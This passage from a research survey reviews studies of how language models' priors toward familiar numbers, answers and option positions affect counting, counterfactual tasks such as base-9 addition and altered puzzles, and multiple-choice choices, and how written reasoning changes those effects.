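Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the causes in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and told them to return only a number. There were 20 lists for each combination of length and item type, with five item types: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. The models were three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 27B, OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Most date from 2024, and all are much weaker than current leading models.

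The models made different errors on identical lists. The two smaller Qwen models and Gemma often gave a nearby even number when the correct answer was odd. OLMo favored a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama usually counted too low. For Qwen 32B on lists of common words, the pattern was extreme:

| Number of items | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer correct | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
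| Count recovered from internal state | 93% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

The second row comes from a probe, a simple statistical model that Ait Hou and colleagues trained to predict the true count from the language model's internal state just before it answers. Across the seven models, the probe recovered the true count in 85–96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly, against about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In most of these errors, then, the model had information about the true count, but something later seems to have led it to give another number. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this doesn't prove that the model had a usable count.

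Tokenization is also an unlikely cause here. The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as the common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 points. The strings may have been easier to tell apart, which could have offset some harm from the extra tokens.

When Ait Hou and colleagues had the models list the items before answering, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B scored 98–100% on both even and odd lengths. OLMo, which had scored near zero with other wordings of the direct question, rose to 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones. Each result comes from 120 lists. Three other wordings of the direct question had left Qwen with gaps of 80 to 92 points between even and odd lengths, and enumeration removed the gap. Written steps nearly eliminated the effect of the prior on accuracy here, unlike in GPT-4's decoding of ciphers. A weaker preference could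 still exist, since scores near 100% would hide it.

R1-Distill is an exception. It wrote out its reasoning before answering, but still had a 39-point gap between even and odd lengths, almost the same as Qwen 32B's 40 points over all five kinds of item. On lists of common words it was less accurate than Qwen 32B, at 45% against 70%. Ait Hou and colleagues did not test forced enumeration on this model, which might have worked there too. But training a model to reason evidently didn't make it count carefully when the question looked easy.

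Newer models count more accurately with reasoning. Shan and colleagues compared answers with and without a thinking mode in 12 groups of models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. The models counted up to 20 records scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without thinking, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. Accuracy still fell when many records were spread through a long passage, as expected if the chance of missing a record grows with the length of the text.

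They also looked at how the steps help. In Qwen3-8B without thinking, the parts of the network that find the records spread their attention over all of them. With thinking, those parts attended mainly to the record the model was about to list. A simple classifier could tell from the network's internal state how many records the model had listed so far in 98% of cases, compared with 46% for the running count without thinking. This supports the idea that enumeration provides a reliable running tally. But Shan and colleagues varied the number of records and the length of the text, not how common the answer was. Repeating the 2023 neighbor comparison with enumeration, on lists long enough to cause some errors, would fill this gap.

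### When a model's favorite number is not a common one

Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether number frequency could explain the errors. They counted how often each number appeared in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix and compared the counts with OLMo's accuracy. The correlation was 0.66 overall but −0.12 for lists of eight or more items, so the overall figure may mostly reflect that very small numbers are common and easy. The −0.12 is weak evidence because it covers only eight list lengths, from 8 to 15.

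Qwen's errors are harder to explain by number frequency. It counted 85% of 14-item lists correctly but no 15-item lists, although 15 is almost certainly more common in text. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a similar mismatch in small models. When asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14, and the 1B version always answered 8. In the 3B model, 10 was the leading answer in two late layers before a later layer replaced it with 14. The 3B model answered correctly when commas separated the words, so its error depended on the format of the list.

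Some of these preferences grow stronger after pretraining. In OLMo's base model, one mid-range number made up 7% of the wrong answers. Its share rose to 17% after a stage of training on human preferences and to 28% in the final version. Ait Hou and colleagues found no excess of that number in the preference data, so the cause is unknown.

A model can thus have a strong prior that corpus frequency doesn't predict. A test that only compared common and rare numbers could miss this prior, but a tally of wrong answers would reveal it. Enumeration's success on these lists therefore shows that it can overcome such a prior, but not that it removes the advantage that common numbers gave GPT-4 on lists of up to 100.

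### Familiar objects in altered images

A model can copy each item from a text into its list, but in an image it must first find the items, and it may already strongly favor a particular count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 554 pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image shows an ordinary subject, such as a parrot with two legs, and the other shows the same subject with an unusual number of some part, such as four legs. Across 16 models that process both images and text, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

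When the models answered incorrectly on altered images, they gave the object's usual number 77% of the time. Random errors would have landed on it about a third of the time, since each multiple-choice question had three wrong answers and one of them was the usual number. The share was about 74% when models completed a sentence instead of choosing from options. This prior is tied to the object (two legs for a parrot), not to how often a number appears in text. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the object from the image.

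Perception also affects counting. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more. Attention to the altered region was higher when the models answered correctly, by 35% in one model and 20% in another. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best settings for each model.

Explicit reasoning helped little. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on the thinking mode in four models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Gemma 4, average accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points with multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points with sentence completion. With thinking off, all 16 models together gained 4.3 points on multiple-choice questions when warned that some images were altered. The thinking results come from a single run with random sampling, while the baseline always used the most likely token,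 so small differences between models are weak evidence.

The gain may be small because writing more text doesn't improve the model's view of the image. If the model has recognized a dog and defaulted to four legs, it can list four legs as easily as it can write the number four. The thinking mode also didn't require the models to locate each leg before counting it, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would improve their answers.

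## Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can also change a rule that a task normally follows, so that the familiar answer is no longer correct. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. GPT-4 and three other models of that time usually did much worse under the changed rules, whether or not they wrote out steps. For GPT-4, writing out steps narrowed the gap between normal and changed rules on some tasks and widened it on others.

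### Eleven tasks and a comprehension check

Wu and colleagues call a task with a changed rule a counterfactual task. The general procedure stays the same, but the correct answers change. In ordinary addition, for example, a column carries one to the left when it reaches ten. In base 9, it carries at nine:

| | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right column: 6 + 7 makes thirteen | One ten and 3: write 3, carry 1 | One nine and 4: write 4, carry 1 |
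| Left column: 4 + 3 + 1 makes eight | Write 8 | Write 8 |
| 46 + 37 | 83 | 84 |

To add in a base other than 10, a model with a general method of addition only has to carry at a different number, but a model whose skill is specific to base 10 will do much worse.

The other tasks include running programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, naming a note in a well-known tune after a change of key, and finding chords on a retuned guitar. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting places, and the model must judge whether an opening is legal.

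A low score could mean that the model ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that also depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next, such as 30 after 28 in base 9. GPT-4 answered at least 90% of these questions correctly in every base, so it had usually understood the rule. GPT-3.5 answered only 56% correctly in base 11, which makes its failure at base-11 addition harder to interpret.

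### What written steps did to the gaps

Wu and colleagues ran ten of the tasks both with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". These are GPT-4's scores on three of them:

| Task and changed rule | No steps requested: usual rule | No steps requested: changed rule | Steps requested: usual rule | Steps requested: changed rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 8 | 100% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 60.2% | 17.7 → 38.0, wider |
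| Addition, base 9 | 100% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 38.6% | 76.6 → 59.6, narrower |
| Addition, base 11 | 100% | 38.4% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 61.6 → 41.7, narrower |
| Addition, base 16 | 100% | 63.0% | 98.2% | 74.0% | 37.0 → 24.2, narrower |
| Running programs, lists numbered from 1 | 58.4% | 18.6% | 73.5% | 24.8% | 39.8 → 48.7, wider |
| Naming notes, tune in a new key | 48.2% | 20.4% | 64.3% | 44.9% | 27.8 → 19.4, narrower |

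The odds ratios for the last two tasks agree with the gaps, rising from about 6 to 8 for programs and falling from 3.6 to 2.2 for tunes. Addition without steps has no finite odds ratio because GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right. The comparison also isn't a strict test of direct answers, since a model may show some working even without the phrase.

Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap between GPT-4's scores under the usual and changed rules on six of the ten tasks and widened it on four. These counts average over the changed rules within each task and use human judges' scores for the drawing task. The best result came from the card game SET, where chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy under an altered rule from 21% to 61%, while accuracy under the usual rule stayed at 100%. The gap widened when GPT-4 had to work out the positions of objects from compass directions. Its score rose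 from 79% to 98% with the usual directions, but fell from 30% to 26% on average when the directions were swapped, rotated or shuffled.

The gap can also narrow because performance on the familiar task gets worse. When GPT-4 had to identify the subject and verb of a sentence, the accuracy gap between normal and altered word order fell from 22 points to 7, mostly because accuracy on normal English dropped from 88% to 76%.

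Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy the most in some of the weaker models. PaLM-2's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 82.2% in base 10 and from 23.4% to 1.2% in base 16. Claude 1.3's fell from 22.3% to 1.4% in base 8. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 47.5% to 42.5% on guitar chords in the standard tuning and from 39.8% to 20.4% on ukulele chords.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. The phrase may lead a model to treat an easy task as hard and overcomplicate it. Or the model may have memorized the answers without learning how to derive them, so it makes mistakes when it has to write out the derivation. The ukulele results fit the second explanation well. When the strings were retuned, so that memorized fingerings no longer worked, reasoning in steps raised GPT-4's average score from 2% to 10%.

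### Rarer rules and harder rules

One objection is that the changed rules may be harder as well as rarer. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, someone could argue that base 11 is harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, but also that base 9 is harder than base 10 because its sums are longer on average.

The results across bases answer this objection well for addition. Base 8 would be harder than base 9 if longer sums were the problem, and base 16 would be harder than base 11 if extra digits were, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16. Programmers use these two bases, so they are much more common in text than bases 9 and 11. Without a request for steps, all four models did better in both common bases than in either rare one. Asking GPT-4 for steps reduced the average advantage of the common bases from 42 points to 20, partly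 because its score in base 8 fell.

The objection is more serious for tunes. A musician may recall a note in the original key and then transpose it, which takes two steps where the familiar task takes one. Wu and colleagues reply that a model could also store a tune as relations between notes and apply them directly in any key. If it has to go through the original key, it may have learned the tune too narrowly. This is a fair point about what the model has learned, but it doesn't separate the two causes of a low score.

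Worked examples helped GPT-4 with addition more than the phrase alone did:

| Worked examples, with steps | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

One example brought GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 close to its accuracy in base 10. GPT-4 must already have been able to add in base 8, so it probably scored poorly with the phrase alone because it chose a bad method. In bases 11 and 16, a single example lowered accuracy, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits. With 16 examples, GPT-4 still got 11–13% of sums wrong in bases 9, 11 and 16, compared with 0.1% in base 10. Gains were leveling off by then, so Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap.

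Longer numbers widened the gap between base 10 and the other bases. With four-digit numbers and no examples, GPT-4 scored 83% in base 10, 15% in base 9 and 9% in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base-10 accuracy to memorization. But four-digit numbers form 81 million ordered pairs, far too many for GPT-4 to have memorized most of their sums. GPT-4 more likely had a well-practiced procedure for base 10 and made fewer mistakes in each column.

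### Familiar procedures and familiar answers

The gaps in addition are therefore weak evidence about the effect of output probability, because 84 is about as likely as 83 as a piece of text. In base 9, the procedure is rare rather than the answer, as with rare cipher shifts.

Changing a rule can also make the correct answer differ from a familiar one. A model that has often seen "46 + 37 = 83" may write 83 even when the question specifies another base. This preference depends on the wording of the question, so it is not strictly a prior, but it has the same effect. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this error from a mistake in carrying.

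Wu and colleagues' logic task provides better evidence of a pull toward particular answers. They took problems that ask whether some premises imply a conclusion and rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones" throughout, which leaves the logic unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 74.1% without reasoning steps, and from 98.8% to 82.7% with them. Steps narrowed the gap from 20 points to 16, but the odds ratio between the original and rewritten problems rose from about 5 to 17. With steps, GPT-4 made only one error on the 81 original problems, so the higher ratio is weak evidence that its dependence on answer probability grew.

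For the original problems, they also asked each model whether it believed the premises and the conclusion, then used logistic regression to predict which problems the model would get right. If a model followed only the logic, its beliefs would not help predict its accuracy. But all the models did better when the correct label matched their belief about the conclusion, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion and ignored the premises. The models also did better when they believed more of the premises.

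This is a preference for believable answers, and believability is close to output probability but not the same. Wu and colleagues use step-by-step prompting in their analyses unless they state otherwise, so the preference probably persisted when the model wrote out its steps. They don't report a matching regression for answers without steps, so we can't tell whether the steps weakened the preference.

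### Base 7 in reasoning models

Newer models can do most simple sums in other bases. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small test covering several bases. Other researchers have found errors, including both kinds, in longer problems or weaker models.

*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 added 411 and 421200 in base 5 with written steps and answered 422211 instead of 422111. The base-10 sum is 421611, so the model did not give the familiar answer. It got one digit wrong, as one would expect if it sometimes makes mistakes when carrying out steps.

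Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, give an example of the other kind. They used Wu and colleagues' addition prompt on small open models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, a model based on Llama 8B correctly worked out that 6 + 5 makes eleven, which is one seven and 4, and that it should write 4 and carry 1. But it then answered 116, the sum in base 10, instead of 146. GPT-4 sometimes made a similar error when decoding a cipher, giving a wrong answer after a correct chain.

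When Nguyen and colleagues made the same model begin its reasoning with "Okay", it wrote a longer chain. It converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the sum back, then added the original numbers directly in base 7. The two results matched, and it answered 146. Openings that led to such checking raised accuracy on base-7 sums by up to 60%. By default, the models mostly reasoned without checking.

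More checking can also lead a model to abandon a familiar answer that is correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same study correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece after a short chain. When it started with "Okay", it produced a long chain, went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki, and chose Thessaloniki.

Liu, Wang and colleagues made the largest recent comparison of bases in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). They gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. The base-7 prompts included an explanation of how to carry and an instruction to work step by step. Each combination of base, operation and length had 50 problems, and each model attempted every problem 32 times.

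Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. The cap of 10,240 tokens per attempt may have cut some long multiplications short, so some of these failures may not be reasoning errors. All eight models are also much weaker than the current leading models. Still, the results show that training a model to reason doesn't by itself make an unfamiliar base as easy as base 10.

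Repeated attempts also suggest what kind of errors the models made. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 93%. This model could therefore carry out the procedure but usually made a mistake along the way, rather than always giving the same familiar answer. On six-digit multiplication, a larger model rose from 14% to 84%. The same calculation predicts 99%, so some of those problems must have been much harder for it than others.

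Liu and colleagues did not test the models without reasoning, so their data can't show how much the steps reduced the gap. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* includes direct prompts and uses base 2 as its rare variant.

### A shuffled alphabet

Another dispute over changed rules concerns analogies between strings of letters. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many kinds of analogy without training examples. Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, responded with problems based on a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse on these problems, and the critics argued that the models' earlier success depended on similarity to training data.

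In one such problem, the shuffled alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t. The string "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", and the model must change "k w b f" in the same way. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the last letter must move two places, from f to t, which gives "k w b t".

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that these problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. GPT-4 did about as well as human participants when it could write and run Python code, but significantly worse when it couldn't. Performance was nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 can't just have memorized the critics' published problems.

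However, some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than the code. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and typically did so at length. They did not test GPT-4 with written reasoning and no code.

They also state that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in the full response they print, it also used code to apply the rule. The code first found the positions of the letters, and GPT-4 used them to state the rule in words. Further code then moved the last letter two places and assembled the answer. GPT-4 still had to discover the rule and write the program, which supports their view that it could handle the analogy.

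With code, GPT-4 still got 50 of 120 problems wrong. Webb and colleagues classify 23 of these errors as valid answers under a different rule. Ten of the problems required GPT-4 to extend a string by a letter two places further on. It got nine wrong because it assumed the interval was one place, the more usual pattern, instead of using code to measure it. On the tenth it measured the interval and answered correctly. This fits Webb and colleagues' claim that counting was the weak point, but it also shows GPT-4 relying on a familiar pattern when it did not measure the interval.

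### Famous puzzles made trivial

Changed rules can make a task harder, but researchers can also change a familiar problem to make it easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, but proving it takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

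All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. These are six of them, with the number of wrong answers that repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly:

| | Original puzzles | Easy versions | Gap | Errors that repeated the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a thinking mode** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 56 points | 31 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 29 points | 14 of 50 |
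| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 27 points | 22 of 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 31 points | 20 of 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 28 points | Not counted |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13 points | Not counted |

Reasoning models were generally more accurate on the easy versions, but their gaps were not always smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, had about the same gap as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still sometimes gave the memorized solution to the original task, which accounted for more than half of their errors, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 28% for Claude.

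The same problem could occur even when the answer was correct. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by adapting the impossibility proof from the original puzzle. It inferred that an all-maroon group was possible because the proof no longer ruled one out. Its reasoning did not include the simple solution of pairing the purple chameleons with the yellow ones.

To check whether familiar wording caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings but the same logic. Chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams when they meet. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, DeepSeek-R1 from 67% to 73% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Because the logic is the same, these gains measure the harm done by a familiar answer more cleanly than the gap between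 the original and easy puzzles does. The harm was smaller in most of the reasoning models, and in o3 it was only about three puzzles. o3 also did about as well on the easy versions of these 64 puzzles as on the originals.

### Counterintuitive probability problems in 2026

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested much newer models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* They ran eight pairs of versions, with reasoning switched on in one and off in the other. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 standard textbook problems and 59% on 20 problems chosen because intuition tends to give the wrong answer.

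Reasoning helped only modestly on the standard problems, where most models scored close to 100%. It helped considerably more on the counterintuitive ones for every model except Mistral Large 3. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on these, at 84%. But the two sets contain different problems, so the 37-point difference between them may partly reflect difficulty. With only 20 counterintuitive problems, a few unusually hard ones could also change the average considerably.

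Avena and colleagues controlled for this better by comparing well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the probabilistic structure but changed the story. Average performance fell by over 20% on the disguised versions. Most of the lowest-scoring models had reasoning switched off. Some stronger models recognized the original paradox behind the new story, so the true effect of familiarity could be larger.

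One problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door to win the car. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which is the prize the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary one.

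The contestant can't have picked the ordinary sheep, since it is behind the open door. If the contestant picked the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the golden sheep as the car, and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the correct answer to the familiar version of the puzzle.

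Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to the prompt, presented as the user's opinion. When they supported it with an argument that another model had generated, average accuracy fell by 34% relative to the original scores, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the drop. Written steps may make a model less likely to repeat an answer from its training data without necessarily making it less likely to give a wrong answer backed by a plausible argument.

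## Multiple-choice questions: when reasoning strengthens a prior preference

A model may favor some answer letters in a multiple-choice test regardless of the question, and writing out its reasoning can strengthen that preference, even though working through the question should give it better grounds for choosing. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024 under another title) found that a small model's answers were spread less evenly across the letters when it wrote out steps. Two later studies of small models also found that prior preferences survived or grew. Results for reasoning models are more encouraging, but they come from different kinds of task.

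### Base rates for four letters

Moore and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They first measured the base-rate probability of each label, meaning the probability the model gives to "A", "B", "C" or "D" when the question carries no information. They replaced the question with the word QUESTION and every option with CHOICE, ended the prompt with "I believe the correct answer is choice", and recorded how likely each letter was to come next. They averaged the results over every ordering of the letters. A and D had higher base rates than B and C.

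The same group had found in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) that differences in base rates affect MMLU scores, much as a habit of guessing A when unsure would affect a student's scores.

To get the model's answers to real questions, they made four copies of the prompt, each ending with a question about a different option, such as "do you believe choice B is most correct?". They measured the probability of "Yes" for each copy and counted the option with the highest probability as the answer, instead of asking the model to write a letter. They call this "counterfactual prompting", but it is only a way of scoring the options and is unrelated to tasks whose rules have changed.

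In the CoT version, the prompt added "Let's think step by step" and the model wrote up to 100 tokens before the final query. Moore and colleagues repeated this ten times per question and averaged the probabilities of "Yes". In a third version, the model reasoned about each option separately.

| | Variance in label choices explained by base rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No written steps | 68% | 38.0% |
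| "Let's think step by step" | 93% | 35.6% |
| Reasoning about each option separately | 35% | 42.8% |
| Answer key | 8% | |

The percentages in the first column are squared correlations. For each subject, Moore and colleagues correlated the base rates of the four letters with how often the model chose each letter, then combined the subjects. A figure of 93% therefore means that how often the model chose each letter closely followed the base rates, not that base rates decided 93% of the answers.

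Without reasoning steps, the model favored C and tended to avoid D. With them, it chose C most of the time, rarely chose A and never chose D, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters. A model that always answered C would score about 25%, so this one was still using the questions to some extent.

### A strong correlation in the wrong direction

The strong correlations were negative. The model avoided the letters with the highest base rates and favored C, one of the two letters with low base rates. Moore and colleagues call this "anti-confirmation bias" and offer no explanation for it. The choice of letter was therefore related to the base rates, but this is not evidence that written steps pulled the model toward the most likely label.

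The scoring method may be part of the reason. The query already contains the letter and the model only has to supply "Yes", so its tendency to write "A" cannot directly raise A's score. When Moore and colleagues also measured the base rates with the "Yes" method, the base rates explained 11% of the variance without steps, less than 0.1% with steps and 12% with separate reasoning. The strong relationship appears only when the base rates come from one form of prompt and the answers from another.

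The correlation also rests on only four letters. If base rates and choices were unrelated and roughly normally distributed, a squared correlation of at least 0.68 would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and one of at least 0.93 about 4% of the time. The 57 subjects add little independent evidence, because they share the same four base rates and the model mostly favored the same letter across them. The shift toward C is firmer evidence than the rise from 68% to 93%, because it doesn't depend on how the base rates are measured.

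Moore and colleagues suspect that the model picks an option early and then writes reasoning to support it. That could produce the shift toward C, but they infer it from the answers and report no analysis of the chains of thought.

The cap of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, might cut off a chain that takes the options in order before it reaches D. That could help explain why the model never chose D, though not why it avoided A. Cutting a chain short can also remove the part that contributes most to accuracy. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that when chains were stopped at fixed points, their contribution to accuracy stayed modest for most of the chain and jumped at the final step.

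### Reasoning about each option separately

Moore and colleagues call their third method Agnostically Primed Chain-of-Thought, or APriCoT. It works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the question and all four options, then ends with "Let's evaluate choice A step by step."
2. The model writes up to 100 tokens about that option.
3. The researchers ask whether the model believes choice A is most correct, and record the probability of "Yes".
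4. They repeat this with ten new chains and average the results.
5. They do the same for B, C and D, and take the option with the highest average.

The ordinary CoT version scores all four options on the same chains, so a chain that supports C from its first line raises C's score and lowers the others. In APriCoT, the prompt specifies which option each chain is about, and that chain affects only that option's score. Ten of the chains are about D, so the model can't skip it.

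With APriCoT, the model's answers were spread almost as evenly across the four letters as the answer key, and accuracy rose by about seven points over ordinary CoT. But APriCoT uses 40 chains per question where ordinary CoT uses ten, and it allows 100 tokens for each option instead of 100 for all four. Moore and colleagues did not test ordinary CoT with the same total amount of text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning and not from considering each option separately.

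All three accuracy scores are low. If the model could answer some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, 38% accuracy would mean that it could answer about 17% of the questions, and 43% would mean about 24%. A preference for certain letters matters most when a model is guessing, so it probably had more opportunity than usual to affect the answers in this setup. Moore and colleagues tested only one model and warn that the results may not hold for larger models or other model families.

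### How an initial belief shapes the chain

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked more directly for an early commitment to an answer. They measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities it gives the options when it answers without reasoning first. Like a prior, this belief can influence both the chain of thought and the answer drawn from it.

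To separate these two stages, they had four stronger models read each chain and vote on which answer it supported. The first stage fails when the chain supports a wrong option, and the second fails when the final answer differs from the one the chain supports.

The main case was Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. When the model was confident from the start, its chains were shorter, supported its initial answer more often, and did less to rule out the alternatives. Writing the steps usually didn't change whether a confident answer was right. The more confidently wrong the initial belief was, the lower the final accuracy, but how often the final answer agreed with the chain changed much less. Most of these errors therefore arose while the model was writing the chain. Mistakes in going from the chain to the answer were more common when Mistral's initial belief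 was weak. In GPT-4's cipher decoding, by contrast, the published counts indicate that the prior had most of its effect after the steps were written.

A model can keep a confident initial belief without being biased. If the belief is correct, the chain of thought should support it, and if it is false, the model may get the question wrong both times for the same reason, without the first answer influencing the reasoning. Wan and colleagues report correlations, many of them between averages over groups of questions, which tend to look stronger than correlations across individual questions. A more decisive test would change the model's initial belief while keeping the question the same.

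They also argue that confirmation bias helps explain why CoT works better on some tasks than on others:

| Direct answer → CoT | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 71.1% → 69.0% | 70.5% → 74.2% | 62.3% → 76.6% |
| StrategyQA (questions that need unstated facts) | 59.4% → 62.9% | 64.2% → 66.8% | 57.2% → 60.7% |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | 73.4% → 80.8% | 76.0% → 81.7% | 71.2% → 73.8% |
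| AQuA (algebra problems) | 21.7% → 34.3% | 29.1% → 48.0% | 24.4% → 52.8% |

The gains are largest on algebra, where a model has little basis for a confident first guess. But algebra also requires calculation, and written steps help with that even when there is no bias to overcome. The two versions of StrategyQA are a better comparison. Wan and colleagues expected that supplying the facts would leave less room for prior beliefs and so increase the benefit of CoT. The benefit increased for Mistral and Llama, but not for OLMo. OLMo gained 14 points on CommonsenseQA, so CoT can correct some small models' answers on questions of this kind.

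### Position in a choice between portfolios

A model can also prefer an option because of its place in the list. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, labeled A and B, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They presented every pair twice, swapping the portfolios the second time. A model that chooses by content should favor the same portfolio both times, while a model with a position bias should favor the same position. Averaging the log odds of choosing A, the first option, over the two presentations cancels the effect of content and leaves the position bias. An average of 0 means no position bias, and 0.7 means odds of about two to one in favor of the first option when the portfolios are equally attractive.

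In an additional test, they told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position bias grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth:

| | Bias without steps | Bias with steps | Bias relative to content, without steps | Bias relative to content, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
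| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The last two columns adjust the raw figures for the model's certainty. A model that has just argued for a portfolio is likely to be nearly certain of its final letter, which makes all the log odds more extreme, including the part due to position. Buchanan and Foster separately estimated how strongly each model responds to a portfolio's value, and this response also became stronger with steps. Dividing the position bias by this response gives the extra value the second portfolio would need to make up for its position, in units worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. With steps, this figure rises about threefold for Llama (from 4.5 to 14.4) and Gemma, and by less for Ministral, so greater certainty doesn't account for all of the increase in bias.

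The reversal in Qwen3 is weaker evidence. Even without reasoning steps, Qwen3's bias was 0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and −0.97 on another, so the direction of the bias depended on the pairs as well as the prompt. Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning steps. They suggest that the written reasoning may rationalize the position bias, but they did not test this by examining the chains.

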